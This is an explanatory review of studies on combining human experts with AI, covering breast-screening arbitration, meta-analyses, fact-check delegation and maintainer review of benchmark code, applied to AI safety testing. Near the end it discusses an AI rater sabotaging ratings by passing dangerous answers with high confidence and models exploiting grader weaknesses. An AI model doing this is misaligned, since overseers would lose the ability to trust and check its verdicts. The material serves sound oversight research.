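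Even without AI, the panels in the human arm rejected about 26 of the 352 cancers that the same centres had caught in real life. The study may overestimate this inconsistency, because some of the copied paperwork did not show where the original readers had seen something suspicious, and no patient's care was at stake. The comparison is also one-sided because the 352 included only cancers for which the centre had recalled the woman at the time, so a new panel could match the original result but not beat it.

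### Panels that review only the AI's extra flags

The Scottish GEMINI evaluation used arbitration to add the AI's findings to those of two human readers. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) covers 10,889 women screened in Aberdeen in 2023. The readers and the usual arbitrator worked without seeing the AI's output. If they decided not to recall a woman whom the AI had flagged for recall, two or three senior readers looked at the AI's marks and decided again.

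This happened 1,345 times. The senior readers dismissed 96% of the flags, usually because comparison with an earlier mammogram showed no notable change or the marked area looked benign. Nearly two-thirds of the reviews took 30 seconds or less. The readers recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. Routine screening had found cancer in 106 others. Four of the 11 had already been through ordinary arbitration, where nobody had seen the AI's marks.

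The instructions may have helped, because they required the senior readers to recall women even for subtle changes, using a standard the screening programme applies when it reviews missed cancers. The London readers followed their normal arbitration practice.

de Vries and colleagues take the quick dismissals as a sign that senior readers could assess the AI critically. That is plausible, since an obviously harmless spot doesn't need two minutes. The readers recalled fewer than 1% of the women whose reviews took up to 30 seconds, compared with 17% of those whose reviews took one to two minutes. But readers who dismissed most flags out of habit would also be quick, and the three-year follow-up that could separate skill from habit isn't available yet. If the 1,290 dismissed women developed cancer at the 3.3% rate from London, there would be about 43 later cases, four times as many as the panel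 found. The true number may well be lower, because the Aberdeen AI flagged a larger share of women and its flags were probably weaker evidence.

GEMINI and the London study conflict less than they seem to, because GEMINI has so far counted only the correct flags that its panel accepted, while Warren and colleagues could also count those their panel rejected.

The Aberdeen researchers also simulated a way to free up time for the extra reviews. The AI would replace the second reader only when neither it nor the first reader recommended recall, and the senior panel would still review the extra cases the AI flagged. This would still detect the 11 additional cancers, leave the recall rate almost unchanged and cut human readings by 19% to 31%, depending on the size of the panel.

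Sensitivity figures can be misleading when the arbitrators' decisions also define the correct answer. In the German study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) added an AI to double reading for 15,356 women. A panel of two readers and a programme director could see the AI's results. The AI's flags led to 149 more recalls and 10 more cancers detected, so about one in 15 of the extra recalls found cancer, compared with one in five in Aberdeen. Nine of the ten cancers were of a slower-growing, lower-risk type. Lehnen and colleagues report a sensitivity of 100% for the two readers and the AI together, but they counted a woman as healthy if the panel decided she needed no further tests, so a cancer the panel wrongly dismissed would not have counted as missed.

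### A higher bar for the machine

Arbitrators may also treat a flag differently depending on whether a radiologist or AI raised it. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 54,991 women, panels discussed cases flagged by AI or by either of two radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* and Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* report the results.

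| Who flagged the woman | Share the panel recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| The AI | 4.6% | 22% |
| Two radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| One radiologist and the AI | 38.6% | 25% |

The panels recalled women flagged only by the AI a third as often as those flagged only by one radiologist. Yet the AI's flags led to about ten cancer diagnoses per 1,000 women flagged, compared with about five for the radiologist's. Each case had one vote out of three for recall, so the vote count can't explain the difference.

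Even this doesn't prove that the panels should have recalled more of the women flagged by the AI. The panels may have picked out the few obvious cancers and correctly dismissed the rest, which would also produce a high cancer rate among the recalled women. The researchers planned to check this by counting interval cancers among the dismissed women.

### Choosing and checking an arbitrator

An automated grader adds most when it catches a violation that the human reviewer missed, but an arbitrator with the same training as the reviewer may miss it too. Suppose a grader correctly flags 100 violations that an expert has passed, and the arbitrator normally recognises 80% of violations. If the arbitrator's mistakes are independent of the expert's, the arbitrator will confirm 80 of the flags. If they share a blind spot covering half of the cases, the arbitrator will confirm only 40. The final results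 will then look much like those of two experts working without a grader. This is roughly what happened in London.

Testers could reduce this problem by choosing an arbitrator from another specialty or, where possible, by replacing the third opinion with a test. If an expert and a grader disagree about whether a model wrote a working exploit, testers can run the exploit in an isolated system. Many disputes can't be settled by a test, and because safety experts often disagree about what is safe, the choice of arbitrator can then decide the result.

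The arbitrator should see any context the grader lacked, but probably shouldn't know which verdict came from the machine. Warren and colleagues couldn't hide this because the AI's boxes appeared on the images and the human reader's opinion was on paper, but testers can easily put two written verdicts into the same format. None of these screening studies compared arbitrators who knew the source with arbitrators who didn't, so the idea that hiding it helps is a guess based on results like those from Sweden.

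Choosing only between recall and dismissal also discards information. A 3.3% chance of a later cancer may not justify an immediate recall, but it could justify an earlier repeat mammogram. Both Warren and colleagues and Martiniussen and colleagues suggest tailoring follow-up to risk. Similarly, evaluators with a disputed transcript could send the model more prompts of the same kind before deciding on a pass or a fail.

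Judging arbitrators' decisions requires following up the cases they dismissed. England launched a trial of AI-aided breast cancer screening in November 2026 that should include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The trial is large enough to show how often arbitrators wrongly overrule an AI, if the researchers follow the women in dismissed cases until their next screening.

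AI testers can keep a record of dismissed flags and review them again when users find a new way around a model's safeguards or an incident reveals a previously unrecognised harm. They can also add transcripts that contain known violations to the disputed ones and count how many of these the arbitrator dismisses. Some of the added violations need to be ones that experts initially missed. Otherwise, an arbitrator who catches only obvious violations would look more accurate than they are.

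## Human-AI combinations across many experiments

Researchers have combined people with AI on many tasks besides breast screening, from spotting fake reviews to writing summaries. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collects 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each one measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

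### What the experiments found

The experiments scored performance in different units, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to Hedges' g:

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation of the scores,

with a small correction for experiments that had few participants. The standard deviation reflects how much individual participants differ. If it is 10 percentage points and the combination scores 5 points below the baseline, g is −0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Many experiments tested several systems or used several measures, so the 106 experiments produced 370 effect sizes.

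Human-AI combinations did better than people working alone, with an average g of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI help would beat about 74% of people without it. The table uses a tougher baseline, which is either people or AI alone, whichever did better.

| Experiments | Effect sizes | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
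| People better than the AI | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than people | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Decisions | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

The overall average depends heavily on which tasks researchers chose. The AI alone outperformed the human alone in two-thirds of the comparisons, and the average would have been close to zero if the split had been even. The row that resembles a tester's own case is therefore more useful than the average. Grading a transcript as safe or unsafe is a decision, so if the grader is more accurate than the expert, the negative results are the relevant ones.

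Results improved from an average g of −0.56 in 2020 to 0.11 in 2023, which Vaccaro and colleagues cautiously call a potential sign of progress. Their supplementary figures suggest another possible explanation, that later experiments used AIs that were weaker relative to the participants. Between 2020 and 2022, the combination's lead over people alone hardly changed, while its result against the AI alone rose from −0.21 to 0.82. Relatively weaker AIs would produce this pattern even if nobody had become better at working with them.

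### Two tasks with equally accurate AIs

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with experiments by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used the same interface and participant pool for several tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks below.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

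In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone suggests that people who outperform the AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. The percentages fit this idea. If people and the AI made mistakes independently, exactly one of them would be right on about 48% of the hotel reviews and 36% of the birds. To reach their final scores, participants would have had to choose the right answer in about 60% of those hotel cases and 86% of those bird cases. Always siding with the AI would have given them the right answer in 69% of those hotel cases.

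People may also need practice to learn when to trust an AI, and few of the experiments offered any. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice round, and only 10 papers included conditions in which participants were told the correct answers as they went along. When the AI explained its answers and participants got this feedback, the average g was 0.30, although the interval included zero. With explanations but no feedback, it was −0.31. No experiment varied feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap. The result is still discouraging for AI testers, because safety reviewers seldom find out whether a verdict was right.

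### Experiments with generative AI

All these systems date from 2023 or earlier. Many were image classifiers or simple statistical models, and 65 of the effect sizes came from experiments in which researchers only simulated an AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers as of October 2026. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35).

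The second figure rests on only 171 effect sizes, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. Without that test, their experiments can show that AI helps people but not whether adding a person improves on the AI's own results. The update also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so the models in it are older than those now in use. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the three researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. A second agent from a different model family mostly agreed with the first, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models from different families may still make similar errors. The same caution applies when testers use one AI grader to validate another.

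Individual studies disagree about whether people using an AI model outperform the model alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people answered 55.5% of questions correctly alone, and that people using GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. Using the model helped people even on questions it could not solve alone. In Kong and colleagues' multiple-choice data, however, GPT-4o alone did better than the people using it. The two analyses may have measured the model's solo performance differently, since a model's score depends on how researchers prompt it.

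In medicine, the effect of AI assistance depends heavily on whether the AI is right. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians corrected wrong diagnoses with an AI's help, especially in cases of extremely rare diseases, but sometimes gave up correct ones. The review *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study in which a systematically biased AI lowered the accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this loss.

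The better results for creating content also depend on how people and AI divide the work. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2026) compared three ways of writing a 1,000-word creative piece with an AI. When the AI planned, drafted and edited the text and people mainly accepted or rejected its output, the quality of the text and the writers' satisfaction were lower, and the work took about as long as with the other methods.

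### Diagnoses that nobody shared

In more than 95% of the systems in the first meta-analysis, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) instead used a rule to combine answers that people and AIs had given separately. Their study, done at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, used data from an online platform where doctors practise on written cases.

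The data contained 40,762 physician diagnoses of 2,133 cases. Each diagnosis was a ranked list of one or more possible diseases. Zöller and colleagues gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses. Software then matched different names for the same disease. The reference standard was the case author's diagnosis, which a panel of doctors had checked before anyone attempted the case.

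The combination rule gives a disease one point for a first place, half a point for a second, a third of a point for a third, and so on. It multiplies these points by a weight based on the accuracy of whoever made the list, then adds them up. Suppose a physician and a model have equal weights. The physician lists pneumonia and then heart failure, and the model lists heart failure and then asthma. Heart failure wins with 1.5 points, ahead of pneumonia with 1 and asthma with 0.5. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one because many had solved only a few cases. The researchers set the weights on some of the cases and measured accuracy on the rest.

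Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, and the five models pooled beat 85% of physicians. Yet adding a single physician's list improved every model, and mixed groups did better than groups of only physicians or only models. The correct diagnosis was missing from a model's list in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician had listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, so a physician could supply the diagnosis a model missed in at least one case in ten overall.

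Pooling worked partly because wrong diagnoses were scattered. The study's medical vocabulary contains more than 83,000 disorders, so two judges who are both wrong will often name different diseases, and neither disease gets many points. The models agreed with each other more than with the physicians, especially when the models were wrong, so adding a physician helped more than adding another model. Pooling helps less with a yes-or-no safety verdict, because two judges who are both wrong must have given the same answer.

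The researchers assembled the groups afterwards from recorded answers, so no group actually worked together. The platform's editors had also chosen cases partly for their teaching value, and Zöller and colleagues expect smaller gains in a real clinic.

### Advice and separate answers on the same cases

The two sets of results are compatible. The mixed diagnostic groups show that people can know things the AI doesn't, while the meta-analyses show that people often fail to use both sources well when they have to combine them in their heads. The radiologists who saw an AI's probabilities had the same difficulty, and the older comparisons of clinicians with formulas also favoured combining evidence by a rule. But the diagnostic study also differed from most of the earlier experiments in its tasks and AIs, so a fair test has to compare combining by a rule with combining by judgment on the same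 cases.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of combining human and AI judgment, using ten datasets of yes-or-no decisions on subjects including skin cancer, deepfakes and predictions of rearrest. The datasets contained over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. In the first method, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the second, called arbitration, a person and an AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a tie-breaker who has seen neither answer decides. The researchers simulated arbitration using answers that people had given without AI.

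The separate answers were more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The table shows what happened when the first person and the AI disagreed.

| Disagreement | Share of all cases | Correct result with advice | Correct result with a tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, person right | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not it was right. The tie-breaker had no answer to defend and sided with a correct AI twice as often. But the tie-breaker was worse at rejecting the AI's mistakes, probably because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people as well. By these figures, the tie-breaker gains about 7.8 points in the first row and loses about 4.3 in the second.

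This trade is worthwhile only if the AI is right in at least 47% of the disagreements, given the rates in the table. The AI met that threshold in these datasets, but a safety grader wouldn't if nearly all its contested flags were false alarms, as they were for the AI in the London screening study. The tie-breaker also takes extra time in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

Seeing an AI's answers doesn't always make people's mistakes more alike. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) reports a cancer-diagnosis experiment in which participants without AI were right 67.8% of the time individually and 70.5% by majority vote. The vote would have been right 75.6% of the time if their errors had been independent. Participants who had the AI's help during the task shared fewer mistakes with each other, and voting improved their results more. The experiment compared people's mistakes only with each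 other's, so it doesn't show whether the remaining mistakes matched the AI's.

### How good the expert has to be

Even a perfect combination rule can't get much from an expert who is far weaker than the machine or makes the same mistakes. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out how these two factors interact. In their model, each judge gives every possible answer a score. A judge's skill is the gap between the average scores of right and wrong answers, divided by the spread of the scores. Let H be the expert's skill, M the machine's, and r the correlation between their errors. The best possible combination then has a skill S given by

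S² = (H² + M² − 2rHM) / (1 − r²).

Subtracting M² and rearranging gives the improvement over the machine alone:

S² − M² = (H − rM)² / (1 − r²).

This is zero when H equals rM. If H is lower still, the formula shows a gain only because it treats the expert's opinion as evidence for the opposite answer, which no tester would do. If the machine is the better of the two, the expert therefore adds something useful only when

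H / M > r.

In words, the ratio of the expert's skill to the machine's must be greater than the correlation between their errors. The table applies this to a yes-or-no task on which the machine is right 90% of the time. It assumes ideal weights and never gives the expert's opinion a negative weight.

| Expert's accuracy alone | Combined accuracy, r = 0 | Combined accuracy, r = 0.4 | Combined accuracy, r = 0.7 |
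|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96.5% | 93.7% | 91.8% |
| 80% | 93.7% | 90.8% | 90.0% |
| 70% | 91.7% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Steyvers and colleagues measured these correlations with 145 people and five image-recognition networks, all classifying distorted photographs. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, and roughly 0.7 between two people or two networks. A person could therefore be a better partner for a network than a second network, even if the person was less accurate.

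Steyvers and colleagues count a mixed pair as complementary only if it beats both a pair of people and a pair of machines, which is a tougher test than beating each member alone. If the machines are right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no task, the person would need to be right at least 82% of the time to be more useful than a second machine, given the correlations they used for their predictions. If the person's errors were unrelated to the machine's, 70% would be enough.

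To use these formulas, a tester has to estimate r from cases with known answers. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that a person who doesn't know how good the AI's information is can guarantee an improvement when their errors and the AI's are negatively correlated, meaning that each tends to do well where the other does badly. Errors in Steyvers's experiment were positively correlated, so testers shouldn't count on that guarantee.

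### As the machine's lead grows

If an expert is 80% accurate and the expert's errors correlate with the machine's at 0.4, adding the expert with ideal weights raises accuracy by 4.3 points when the machine is also at 80%, by 0.8 points when it is at 90%, and by 0.1 points when it is at 95%. The expert adds nothing once the machine passes about 98%, or about 89% if the errors correlate at 0.7.

The tie-breaking method also has a limit, because two people who agree can outvote the machine. If two people are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, they are right 94% of the time when they agree on a yes-or-no question, so a machine that is right more than 94% of the time does better alone. For people who are right 60% of the time, that threshold is 69%. Fake hotel reviews were again the hard case in Berger's datasets. People were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, and people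 with the AI's help did better than the tie-breaking method in three of the seven conditions with explanations.

Some of the more hopeful results come from experiments that deliberately paired people with models of similar accuracy. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, asked neuroscientists and three Llama 2 models to tell real research summaries from altered ones. The models were slightly more accurate, yet adding a person improved every team of models. The researchers had avoided stronger models because a vastly superior partner might leave people with nothing to add. Teams with a person were reliably better than teams of models only when the researchers weighted each answer by confidence.

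The correlation may not rise just because the AI improves. In the theoretical model by Amin and colleagues, the share of the AI's information that an expert already has stays roughly constant as the AI learns more from the same sources. An expert with knowledge from outside those sources, such as unpublished laboratory experience, could therefore stay useful for longer than one who has read the same textbooks as the AI.

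Average accuracy can also hide the human contribution that matters most in safety testing. Vaccaro and colleagues note that people may be worth including even when an AI is cheaper and more accurate on average, if they prevent rare but very damaging errors. Testers can check this by adding known grader mistakes to a blinded review and counting how many the experts catch. They would need to repeat the count for each new grader, because experts who caught the old grader's mistakes may miss those the new one still makes.

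## Dividing fact-checks between human raters and an AI rater

In the chest X-ray experiment, the best delegation policy often sent cases where the AI was unsure to radiologists who hadn't seen its answer. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tried delegation on a task closer to AI safety, checking whether sentences written by a language model were true. *Human-AI Complementarity* reports that splitting the work by the AI's confidence gave more accurate results than people or the AI alone.

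### The sentences and the raters

The test set contains 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three people with training in fact-checking labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority label became the reference standard. The researchers dropped any sentence that at least one of the three thought needed no checking.

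The study tested 475 raters from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. They took a short tutorial and then did their own research online. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time. Each sentence had 5.5 ratings on average, and the majority vote was right 80.6% of the time, although the paper's appendix gives 84.7%.

The AI rater was a Gemini 1.5 Pro model that the researchers trained on fact-checks written by people. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations as evidence, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time, better than either figure for the majority vote.

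### The delegation rule

The rule has four steps:

1. The AI checks the same sentence 50 times. Its output varies from run to run, so the verdicts can differ.
2. Software discards the runs with formatting errors, which leaves about 33 on average.
3. The most common verdict becomes the AI's rating. The share of runs that reached it is the AI's confidence, which can't fall below 50% because there are only two verdicts.
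4. If the confidence is above 62%, the AI's rating stands. Otherwise the majority vote of the human raters replaces it.

A sentence goes to human raters if 20 of the AI rater's 33 runs agree (61% confidence), but not if 21 agree (64%).

The rule sent 280 sentences, or 15%, to people. On these the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. The gain in overall accuracy is the share of cases sent to people multiplied by their lead on those cases:

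0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 points.

That raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, or about 30 more sentences rated correctly. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they measured the result on, so the gain is probably slightly overstated. A range of other thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone.

### What the AI's help did to the raters

Jain and colleagues then tested whether people did better with the AI's help on the sentences the AI was unsure about. They compared nine groups that saw different parts of the AI's output to a group that had no help. Each group had about 72 people. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 sentences for most of the groups. Figures marked "about" follow from the paper's overall accuracies or regression results.

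| What the raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Verdict | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | About 53% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% |
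| All of these, plus confidence | 84% | About 45% |
| Two opposing cases, one for each verdict | No clear change | No clear change |

Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped raters a lot when the AI was right and misled them about as much when it was wrong. Since the AI was wrong on four in ten of these sentences, the two effects nearly cancelled out. The same display might help more on sentences where the AI was confident, because it was seldom wrong there. Testers who plan to delegate should therefore evaluate any assistance on the cases people will receive.

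Only the group that saw search results and evidence did significantly better than the unassisted group, at 73.3% compared with 67.3%. This evidence is weaker than the p-value of 0.023 suggests, because with nine independent comparisons, the chance of at least one result that strong by luck is nearly one in five.

A repeat with more raters gave better results still. Majority votes by people who saw the evidence were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the accuracy of the whole mixture to 91.3%. But the researchers had opened this round to everyone from the earlier rounds, and many of the raters had already practised. In a third round, practised raters without any help brought the mixture's accuracy to 90.3%, and showing evidence raised it only to 90.5%. Practice may therefore explain much of the improvement that seemed to come from the evidence. By then, showing everything including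 the confidence made individual raters worse on the 280 sentences (70.0% compared with 74.1%).

A bonus for accuracy didn't stop raters from deferring to the AI either. In a separate test, Jain and colleagues offered raters double their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy, but the AI's reasoning and verdicts still misled them when the AI was wrong.

### When confidence picks out the right cases

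Delegation by confidence helps only if the AI is less accurate when it is less confident, and if people are more accurate than the AI on those cases. Good calibration isn't enough. An AI that is right 88% of the time and always reports 88% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose which cases to send to a person.

Researchers have since struggled to repeat DeepMind's gain on other tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, paired Prolific raters with GPT-5-mini on questions about science, long documents, facts and deception. The model was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. The best delegation rule reached 69.3%, a gain over the model alone that was too small to distinguish from chance. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items. On the deception tasks, the model's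 confidence predicted whether its answers were right no better than chance.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested delegation where it had more room to improve accuracy. They chose 3,957 items on which both people and models make mistakes, including unsafe plans by AI agents and attempts at sabotage. Groups of three human raters were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3%. Always choosing the right source to believe would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of rater, even the best delegation rule for each combination, picked in hindsight, scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

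Shi and colleagues also found that help from the model made people repeat its mistakes. On items that Sonnet got wrong, unassisted groups were right 36.7% of the time, but groups that saw three candidate answers from Sonnet were right only 20.6% of the time. The researchers did not randomly assign raters to these conditions, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the gap.

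None of these raters were specialists in the subjects they judged. A chemist might be much better than GPT-5-mini on the chemistry questions it often gets wrong, which would make delegation more valuable. But using a chemist wouldn't fix a confidence score that selects the wrong questions for human review.

### Learning to defer

The DeepMind rule considers only the AI's confidence. A more general method, learning to defer, also estimates how likely the available person is to be right. The system hands over a case when

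P(the person is right on this case) ≥ P(the AI is right on this case).

If the AI has an 80% chance of being right on a case and a particular expert has a 90% chance, the case goes to the expert, although a fixed threshold of 62% would have left it with the AI. If the AI has a 60% chance and the expert has a 55% chance, the case stays with the AI.

In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) trace the idea of deferral to Chow's 1957 work on machines that could decline to classify a character. In 2018, Madras and colleagues added a model of what happens after the machine declines, and in 2020 Mozannar and Sontag found a sound way to train the classifier and the deferral rule together. The training data must include the expert's answers as well as the correct ones, which makes the method expensive where experts are scarce.

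Most versions assume that the expert is equally reliable all day. Mou and colleagues let the estimated reliability change with time and with the expert's recent record. In image-labelling tests based on the accuracy patterns of three real annotators, this made the combined system 0.9 to 3.3 points more accurate than the standard method did. Replaying the annotators' actual answers gave similar gains, though one was too small to be sure of. The tests on chest X-rays and hate speech used only simulated experts.

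A system that rarely defers also gets little feedback, so it can't detect when a tired expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally sending the expert a case to find out. Testers have a similar reason to check some of the cases an AI handles alone.

### Confident errors and random audits

The DeepMind rule left 1,638 sentences to the AI alone and sent 280 to human raters. The reported accuracies imply that the AI got about 125 of the 1,638 wrong and about 111 of the 280, so no person would check more than half of its mistakes. Even with perfect human raters, the combined accuracy could not have exceeded 93.5%.

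Measuring an AI rater's confidence by how often its runs agree makes it hard to detect errors that it repeats in every run. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls these errors self-consistent. For example, if the rater relies on the same misleading website in all 50 runs and gives the same wrong answer each time, its confidence score is 100%.

Sending more sentences to the same raters wouldn't have helped. On the sentences where the AI was confident, it was right about 92% of the time and the human majority about 82%. If the raters had reviewed all of these sentences, the AI would have been right in at least seven of every ten disagreements. Auditing the AI's confident ratings requires more accurate judges than the raters who handle the uncertain sentences, such as the trained fact-checkers who set the reference standard.

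Those judges can check a random sample. If they check 400 of the 1,638 confident sentences and find 30 errors, the error rate among all the confident sentences is probably between 5% and 11%. Checking only sentences that look suspicious would not give this estimate. The judges correct only the 30 errors they find, but testers can use their labels to assess whether the threshold is safe and to correct an overall score.

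*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) uses a random sample to set the threshold. Experts label the sample, and the tester estimates how many errors the AI would leave at each possible threshold. The tester then picks a threshold that should keep the total error below a chosen limit, and experts label every item where the AI's confidence falls below it. In the DeepMind data, the confident errors alone are 6.5% of all sentences, so a limit of 5% would have required experts to check more than the 280.

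*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) extends this to decisions that arrive one at a time. Its method chooses whether to audit each one as it arrives and, over a long run, keeps the share of uncorrected errors within a set limit, even if the AI's errors change in response to earlier audits.

An audit can also include extra cases that look doubtful, as long as the tester counts them separately. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 medical claims that an automated checker had accepted, without seeing its verdicts. They found errors in 2 of 89 claims chosen at random and in 3 of 11 on which the system's judges had disagreed. Weighting the two groups by how common they were gave an estimated error rate of 3.2%, or about 450 of the 14,274 accepted claims, with a plausible range of roughly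 100 to 960. Counting all 100 claims equally would have raised the estimate to 5%, because errors were more common among the disputed claims.

### Whether people will still be needed

Jain and colleagues give three reasons to keep people involved as models improve. People may keep noticing things that AIs miss, which would also make it harder for a model to exploit its grader's weaknesses. They are also the authority on human values. And an AI rater might deliberately sabotage the ratings, so people need to be able to check it.

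Some recent evidence supports the first reason. Shi and colleagues found that errors correlated at 0.41 between people and models, compared with 0.60 between two models from different companies. But people may not be able to help on some tasks. On one set of short factual questions, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini was right 98.3% of the time and the human majority 81.7%, and they left that set out of their delegation tests.

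The possibility of sabotage by the AI rater is a good reason to involve human raters, but it gives little support for using the AI's confidence to decide which cases they check. An AI rater could sabotage the process by passing a dangerous answer with high confidence, and no person would see the case. A random audit would at least give each such case a chance of being checked.

The argument from values drew the most criticism when Bridgers, Jain and colleagues presented the work in an online post. They had written that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. One commenter replied that people's answers need interpretation because they vary with context and people sometimes reject them on reflection. The commenter also expected AI to predict people's answers well enough that asking them would become unnecessary.

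Bridgers answered that an action nobody would endorse, even after careful thought, can't be in line with human values. She also asked how anyone would know that the AI's predictions were right without consulting people. Her reply is strong, but it justifies less human involvement than the paper's delegation rule requires. To check an AI's predictions of a committee's verdicts, testers could convene the committee for a random sample of cases and let the AI decide the rest.

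Jain and others have since left Google DeepMind to found a nonprofit that builds combined human and AI judges. A reader commenting on its launch post, *Sampura Research: Human-AI Complementarity for Alignment*, objected that reasonable people could disagree about the right verdict on matters such as cultural bias or dependence on AI companions. The DeepMind study mostly avoided this problem by asking whether sentences were true. When the people who set the reference standard disagree about what is acceptable, there is no undisputed answer to use in testing a delegation rule or conducting an audit.

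## Software maintainers reviewing code that passed automated tests

In DeepMind's fact-checking study, people and the AI rater answered the same question, so people could help only by answering it better. Experts can also judge qualities that an automated evaluation doesn't measure. This can matter a lot for coding benchmarks, many of which count an AI's work as correct if it passes a set of tests. In real software projects, developers called maintainers decide which changes to accept.

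SWE-bench Verified is one such benchmark, with 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model gets a report of a problem and the code from before it was fixed, and has to write a fix. Automated tests that the model can't see then check whether the problem is gone and whether the rest of the program still works.

### What the maintainers reviewed

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, published a study in which four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. The changes came from five models dating from mid-2024 to late 2025, and 265 of them had passed the benchmark's tests.

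The maintainers said whether they would accept each change or send it back, and gave a main reason for each rejection. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written the code, though they may sometimes have guessed from its style. METR couldn't run the projects' usual checks on such old code, so it told the maintainers instead that the changes had passed automated tests. They therefore knew the automated result, unlike a blinded second reader in breast screening. If this made them more lenient, METR's results understate the gap between the test results and the maintainers' judgments. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which a project would normally require.

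### Adjusting for strict or inconsistent reviewers

A maintainer who rejects an AI's change might have rejected a good human change too. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. A model that wrote code as good as these changes would therefore be expected to score about 68%, not 100%.

Maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's attempts, its adjusted score would be 34/68, or 50%. All the human changes passed the automated tests, so the automated scores needed no adjustment. METR counted attempts that failed the tests as rejected.

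The table shows the averages for the five models, worked out from the two gaps that METR reports.

| | Automated tests | Maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human changes accepted | 100% | 68% | |
| AI attempts accepted | about 57.6% | about 22.7% | 34.9 points |
| AI attempts, relative to human changes | about 57.6% | about 33.4% | 24.2 points |

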